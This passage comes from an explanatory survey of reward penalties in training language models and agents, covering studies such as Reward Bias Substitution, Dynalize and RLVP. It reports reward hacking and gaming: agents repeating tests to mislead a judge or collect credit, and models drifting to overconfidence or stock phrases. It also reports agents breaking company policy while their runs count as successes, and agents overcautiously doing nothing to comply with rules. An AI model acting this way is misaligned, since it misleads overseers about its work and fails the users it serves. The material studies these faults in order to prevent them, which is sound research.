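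*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, introduces a test of whether training makes a model care about reward as such. The researchers use invented documents to teach a model that its grader favours one thing and another authority, such as the user or the law, favours something else. Then they measure how reinforcement learning changes whom the model tries to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and found no shift towards the grader. Olmo 3 is only one model, but the result shows that this training does not always produce reward-seeking.

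Baum's analysis correctly describes which behaviour a reward function favours, but it cannot be used to predict whether a given model will find that behaviour, or how soon. For a developer whose agents could do serious harm, that uncertainty is a reason not to let safety depend on a penalty alone.

### Suppressing one habit and strengthening another

Even with a perfect detector, a penalty on one fault can make another worse. This happens most easily when the main reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reward models tend to give higher scores to superficial features, such as length, flattery and a confident tone, because answers that people like often have them.

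The table shows three possible answers to a question the model is unsure about, with invented scores.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Score after a 2-point penalty for length |
|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 5 | 3 |
| Short and overconfident | 4 | 4 |
| Short and cautious | 3 | 3 |

Without the penalty, training favours the long answer. With it, the overconfident answer scores highest, although the designer wants the short, cautious one. The reward model already gave confident answers higher scores, and this determines the outcome once length no longer does.

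Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on a reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express too much confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the reward model alone did not cause the effect.

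Length and flattery were linked in the responses of eight language models. Links like this allow a penalty on one habit to affect another.

The 1999 theorem on safe shaping does not cover length penalties. When a model gives a single answer to a prompt, potential-based shaping adds the same number to the score of every possible answer to that prompt, so it cannot change their order. A length penalty is meant to change the order, and it puts a longer answer below a shorter one whenever the longer answer's lead in score is smaller than its extra penalty.

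Lamparth and colleagues also proved that the usual tests cannot reveal the problem. Developers typically check a corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers, for example by counting how often it prefers the better of two. The collection may contain few short, overconfident answers, because the model hasn't yet learned to write them. A corrected reward can then score equally well whether training with it will remove the bias, replace it with another or make the answers worse in some other way. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the collection doesn't help, because the rewards that lead to these outcomes differ on answers that the collection barely covers.

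Testing the answers that the model writes after training distinguishes these cases if the developer measures several habits at once. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another. Their own test covers only the habits that someone thought to measure, much as a list of forbidden side effects covers only the accidents that its author foresaw.

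Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to penalise several faults at once, noting that a length penalty does not stop a model from gaming its tests. They compare a model's responses from before and after training to reconstruct what the training rewarded, then split that reward into separate features. Features that are unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking count as faults. The developer can subtract these features with a fixed weight, or set a limit on them and let a multiplier adjust the weight, as with the game character and the lava. The methods reduced reward hacking and kept other abilities within 3% of the original model. However, the methods need examples of each kind of hacking, so a new kind goes unpenalised until someone notices it and collects examples.

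### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for new habits while training is still going on. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent responses every five steps, together with their scores from the reward model. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes at most one new penalty. A second, smaller language model checks every response against the current list. The reward is

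r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in the response)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list once no response in a sample triggers it. The training method omits the division by the standard deviation, so the weight of 0.5 keeps its meaning.

The researchers trained a model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks: replying to a counselling patient and writing short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

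| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher reward-model scores than Dynalize in both tasks, but quality rose at first and then fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, quality peaked higher and declined less. Language models judged the quality, and one of them, GLM 5.2, had also written the penalties. Two other judges gave similar results for counselling.

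Over the whole run, Dynalize introduced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. They covered faults such as asking several questions at once, explaining science the patient did not ask about, and padding a story with repeated plot. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so the list tended to grow. By the end of training, counselling replies from the model trained without penalties contained more than four of the listed faults each, on average, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with Dynalize.

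Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to its original 30,000 training examples. Each new pair contained a good reply with none of the listed faults and a reply with at least one. A model trained on the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse. When used with the new reward model, Dynalize produced mostly different penalties from before. Correcting the known faults had evidently exposed others, as one would expect from the work on bias substitution. The old and new reward models had accuracies of 78.5% and 78.6% on a fixed test set, so that test did not reveal the change.

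Longer conversations did not remove the need for penalties either. The researchers let the model exchange several messages with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could detect repetitive habits in the earlier replies. Quality still declined without penalties and stayed high with them.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the model's responses. In the main counselling run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it did without penalties until the list of faults included it. The method also needs a second language model to check every response, which adds to the cost of training. Baldo and colleagues studied each task separately and note that faults may be harder to find when a model trains on many kinds of task at once.

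Penalizing each conversation separately works poorly for some of these faults. Beginning a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, but most replies do it. Because the judge scores one conversation at a time, the penalty discourages every instance equally, including those that suit the conversation. A limit on the share of replies that may begin this way, like the one Roy and colleagues set for steps in lava, would express the aim more directly.

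## Phone and terminal agents: penalising rule-breaking step by step

An assistant that makes phone calls for its user should call only during business hours, stop ringing someone who doesn't answer, and complete a bank's identity check before asking for anything. The task can succeed without following these rules, and breaking them can make success look more likely. A reward for success alone therefore gives the assistant no incentive to follow the rules, or encourages it to break them. *RLVP*, the July 2026 paper that named the inaction trap, makes the strongest recent case for using penalties in such cases. Its subtitle, *Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome*, summarises the method.

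The problem also affects much larger models than the ones in that paper. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve airline and shop customers under written policies. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as misstating the company's policy or ignoring a customer's stated preference. When only successes without violations were counted, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of the tasks. GPT-5 judged the violations, including its own, so the exact shares are uncertain.

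### How a penalty reaches the offending step

The method in *RLVP* needs a program that can check each action. If an agent overwrites a file it has never read, the program subtracts λ points from the reward for that step. If the agent reads the file first, as the rule requires, the program adds β points. The agent also gets an outcome reward for completing the task.

Training uses GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The researchers normalise the step signal separately from the outcome reward and apply it only to the tokens of the step it scores. In a series of file-handling tasks, adding both signals into one total doubled the number of attempts the model needed to reach the target success rate.

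GRPO can learn only from differences within a group. For G attempts with rewards rᵢ and mean r̄, the variance is

Var = (1/G) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and a share p of the attempts succeed, the variance of the reward for success is p(1 − p), which is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed. If a share v of the attempts break a rule once and lose λ points, the variance of the penalty is λ²v(1 − v). That doesn't depend on p, so the agent can still learn from the penalty when every attempt fails.

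Suppose eight attempts at a phone task all fail, and five of them include a call before the office opens. The outcome reward is 0 for all eight. With λ at 1 and no credits, the five attempts with early calls get an advantage of −0.77 and the other three get +1.29, so training discourages early calls even though no attempt completed the task.

If all eight call early, the penalty cancels out as well. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), for example, agents lose 0.05 points for every turn they take to speak, but every response in a group has the same deduction, so training doesn't discourage speaking. A penalty of 0.10 for an invalid request has an effect because only some responses contain one.

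The variance formula is also a reason to penalise the careless action instead of the damage it causes. In *TAP*'s experiments, acting without checking was dangerous in only about 10% of episodes, and the harmful episodes carried between 2% and 10% of the weight in training. Before training, the agents sometimes checked, but they gradually stopped as training went on. A program that penalised every unchecked action, harmful or not, would produce a difference in reward within any group of attempts where the agent checked in only some of them. The designer would have to accept that the agent also checks in the roughly 90% of episodes where checking is unnecessary.

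If the separate normalisation divides by the standard deviation, the overall size of λ and β cancels out, as the weight of a length penalty can. The designer still chooses the ratio of λ to β and the weight of the whole step signal relative to the outcome.

A designer could instead reward partial progress, but that works only if the agent makes some. *RLVP* tested this on software repair, where the natural measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that pass. A model with 30 billion parameters passed none of these tests in 156 attempts, so the model could learn nothing from this measure. In theorem proving, where a program can count the goals left to prove, a reward for progress brought a smaller model to 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training instead of 7.0. Bad moves are usually easier to find than progress, because even a weak agent makes many of them.

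### Results with the full method

On tasks the researchers built for the purpose, agents trained with the full method had high success rates and almost never broke the rules. Agents trained only on the outcome broke them in nearly every episode.

The main test on existing tasks used TerminalBench, in which an agent administers computer systems by typing commands. The penalties reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for outcome-only training. *RLVP* treats these rates as equal. The gap may be due to chance, but the penalties could also have reduced the agent's successes by about a fifth.

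A model with 8 billion parameters learned from step-level penalties and credits on software repairs that it could not complete. With only the outcome reward, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the step-level penalties and credits added, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the model ran tests 7.6 and 12.9 times per episode, respectively. Part of the increase came directly from the credit given for running tests and making edits. The model also stopped repeating failed commands and submitting untested edits, but it still fixed essentially no bugs.

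### Four design rules and the failures behind them

*RLVP* advises designers to penalise a concrete action that a program can verify and that doesn't itself determine the outcome. The outcome reward already discourages actions that cause failure, so a penalty is most useful when the outcome gives no information about the action.

The paper's own results on τ-bench complicate this advice. The researchers gave an airline agent general rules of good practice, such as confirming before making a risky change. The agent soon learned to comply by making no risky changes, and its performance collapsed. Rules that also helped with the task, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not have this effect. Even so, an agent trained with rules about valid changes and payments ended with an average reward of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for outcome-only training. The paper concludes that penalties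 work when following the rules helps the agent succeed. But a ban on calling outside business hours, one of its opening examples, doesn't help the agent succeed. Such a rule is probably safe if the agent can easily learn to do the task while obeying it, but risky if the easiest way to obey is to do nothing.

The second rule is to keep the outcome reward and use the penalty only to guide the model's behaviour. The evidence is the experiment behind the inaction trap, in which a 30-billion-parameter model proved theorems and lost points for each invalid step. When the model was trained with this penalty alone, its success fell to essentially zero in all three runs.

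The third rule pairs each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, because a penalty makes one action less likely without indicating which alternative is right. When the researchers removed the credits, agents were slower and less reliable in learning to comply. In the theorem-proving experiment, however, adding a credit to the penalty for invalid steps led to perfect success in one run and collapse in the other two. Three versions without any penalty did not collapse in any run.

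The fourth rule is that the agent must be able to reach the compliant behaviour and must not be able to game the check. The researchers tested the first requirement with a protected file. An agent had to read a separate access list and request permission before changing the file. If it didn't, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The model never read the list, even when instructed to, so it never earned the credit for reading it, and every method based only on rewards ended at zero. After the researchers added a single scripted demonstration, the model succeeded on every new case. The full method therefore starts training with a few demonstrations. When the researchers compared partial versions of the method, leaving out the demonstrations made the results unreliable.

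For the second part, they replaced the checking program with a critic, a copy of the model that judged its own actions. In a customer-service task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, violations averaged 0.38 per episode with the program's penalties and 0.94 with the critic's. The critic found every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. They attribute the failure to the 6% that were wrong, but the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the critic flagged every episode. If about 94% of episodes contained a violation, such a critic would miss nothing and be right 94% of the time. Every attempt would then lose the same number of points, so the penalty would cancel out.

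The program's advantage in this test is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper describes the program as decisive in every run, but average task success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which would result if one of the three runs always succeeded and the other two never did. Violations averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so one run still had roughly 0.9 or more violations per episode, about as many as with the critic.

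### How far the evidence goes

The evidence for *RLVP* is strongest on tasks built to suit the method. Most of the models are small, and on TerminalBench the trained agent failed nine times out of ten. By October 2026, the best model had completed 87.6% of the tasks in version 2.1 of the benchmark (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026). The researchers expect the penalty to work at higher success rates too, because its variance doesn't depend on the outcome, but they list this as untested. A penalty that makes an agent too cautious can also lower a capable agent's success rate by more, and such a drop is hard to detect in an experiment where the agent succeeds only about 10% of the time.

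No experiment involved real phone calls, which would be slow and expensive to repeat. The lead author works at a company that builds such agents and so has an interest in the result. The researchers wrote most of the rules by hand and had to keep them simple enough for a program to check. A program can check whether a call took place during a company's opening hours, but it can't easily decide whether an agent has misrepresented a refund policy. Cao and colleagues found many violations of the latter kind.

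Later work supports step penalties in more capable agents, though the reward design differs. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with an outcome reward, a reward for completing each stage of the work, and a penalty for useless steps. A language model helps judge the stages, and an agent can mislead it by running the same test several times to appear thorough. A program therefore penalises six patterns, including the third identical command in a row and commands that only wait or print fixed text. A flagged step gets a reward of −1 or lower even in a successful attempt, where it could otherwise earn up to 1.5.

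After a short training run with the penalty, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of a set of real software problems. When trained without the penalty, it solved 49.4% and repeated commands 67% more often than before training. With the full reward, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 69.6% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An agent can therefore train with step penalties and still perform well, although the researchers tested removing them only on the smaller model.

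Wang and colleagues gave no credit for avoiding the six patterns, so that the agent couldn't collect points by complying. This contradicts the third rule of *RLVP*, but the two groups penalise different things. An agent can avoid a useless command by doing almost anything else, whereas a required identity check is one specific action that it may never try. Credits do carry the risk Wang and colleagues describe. The software-repair agent in *RLVP* ran tests up to 13 times per episode without fixing a bug, and it may have done so partly because it had learned to collect the credit.

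One way to prevent this is to reward each achievement only once. *ViStep-RL* (2026) rewards an agent that works with images for the change in its progress at each step, so the agent gets nothing more for holding on to a completed subgoal. Each error subtracts 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of subgoals. In a task with five equally weighted subgoals, an error subtracts 0.2 points, the same amount that completing one subgoal adds. The penalty is easy to interpret, but an agent that completes all five subgoals with five errors ends with the same score as one that does nothing.

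### Penalising steps that reveal nothing new

*RLVP* advises against penalising a lack of progress, but *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with a similar penalty. The agent loses 1/40 of the success reward whenever its latest observation matches an earlier one in the episode. In a text game set in a house, impossible actions, such as taking an object that isn't there, all produce the same failure message. The first failure in an episode isn't penalised, but every later one is, even if a different action caused it.

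The researchers trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without, and tested both on the same 128 games in familiar scenes.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per game | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Games in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |

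The agent with the penalty also completed considerably more games, and the results were similar in unfamiliar scenes. This penalty meets the conditions in *RLVP* better than its purpose suggests. A program can detect repetition exactly, and even a weak agent repeats itself often enough to learn from the penalty. The penalty also leaves the agent free to explore, since any new observation avoids it.

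The rule suits a game in which a repeated message usually means a wasted step. In other settings, the penalty would discourage useful checks that return the same result as before, such as confirming that a backup still exists before deleting the original.

### When a person detects the mistake

A person can detect faults that no program can describe. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained a robot arm to insert pegs and lids and to route cables while an operator watched. The operator took control when the robot's movement was likely to cause failure or damage, and the robot lost points for the steps just before that. If the last step before the intervention is t, the reward becomes

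r̃ₜ₋ᵢ = rₜ₋ᵢ − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2

With λ at 0.05 and ρ at 0.6, the robot loses 0.05 points for the last step before an intervention, then 0.03 and 0.018 for the two steps before it. The penalty shrinks because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the problem. At seven steps per second, these three steps span less than half a second. The method therefore penalises even harmless steps just before the intervention and doesn't directly penalise mistakes made earlier.

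The penalties apply only to the first two interventions in an episode, so they total at most 2 × 0.098, or about 0.2 points. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 2, so a robot that needs help but succeeds still scores far more than one that fails, and it has little reason to avoid trying. The small λ contributes more to this than the cap, because even without the cap it would take about 100 interventions to cancel the reward for one success, ignoring discounting. The cap also lets the robot make further mistakes after the second intervention without an extra penalty.

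On an easy peg-insertion task, the robot reached 100% success after 8 minutes of training. Without the penalties for interventions, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. The robot also learned to imitate the movements the operator made after taking over, which mattered even more than the penalties. Without this imitation, it reached only 20% in 30 minutes. The demonstration in *RLVP*'s protected-file task similarly showed the agent an action that it had not found through penalties and credits alone.
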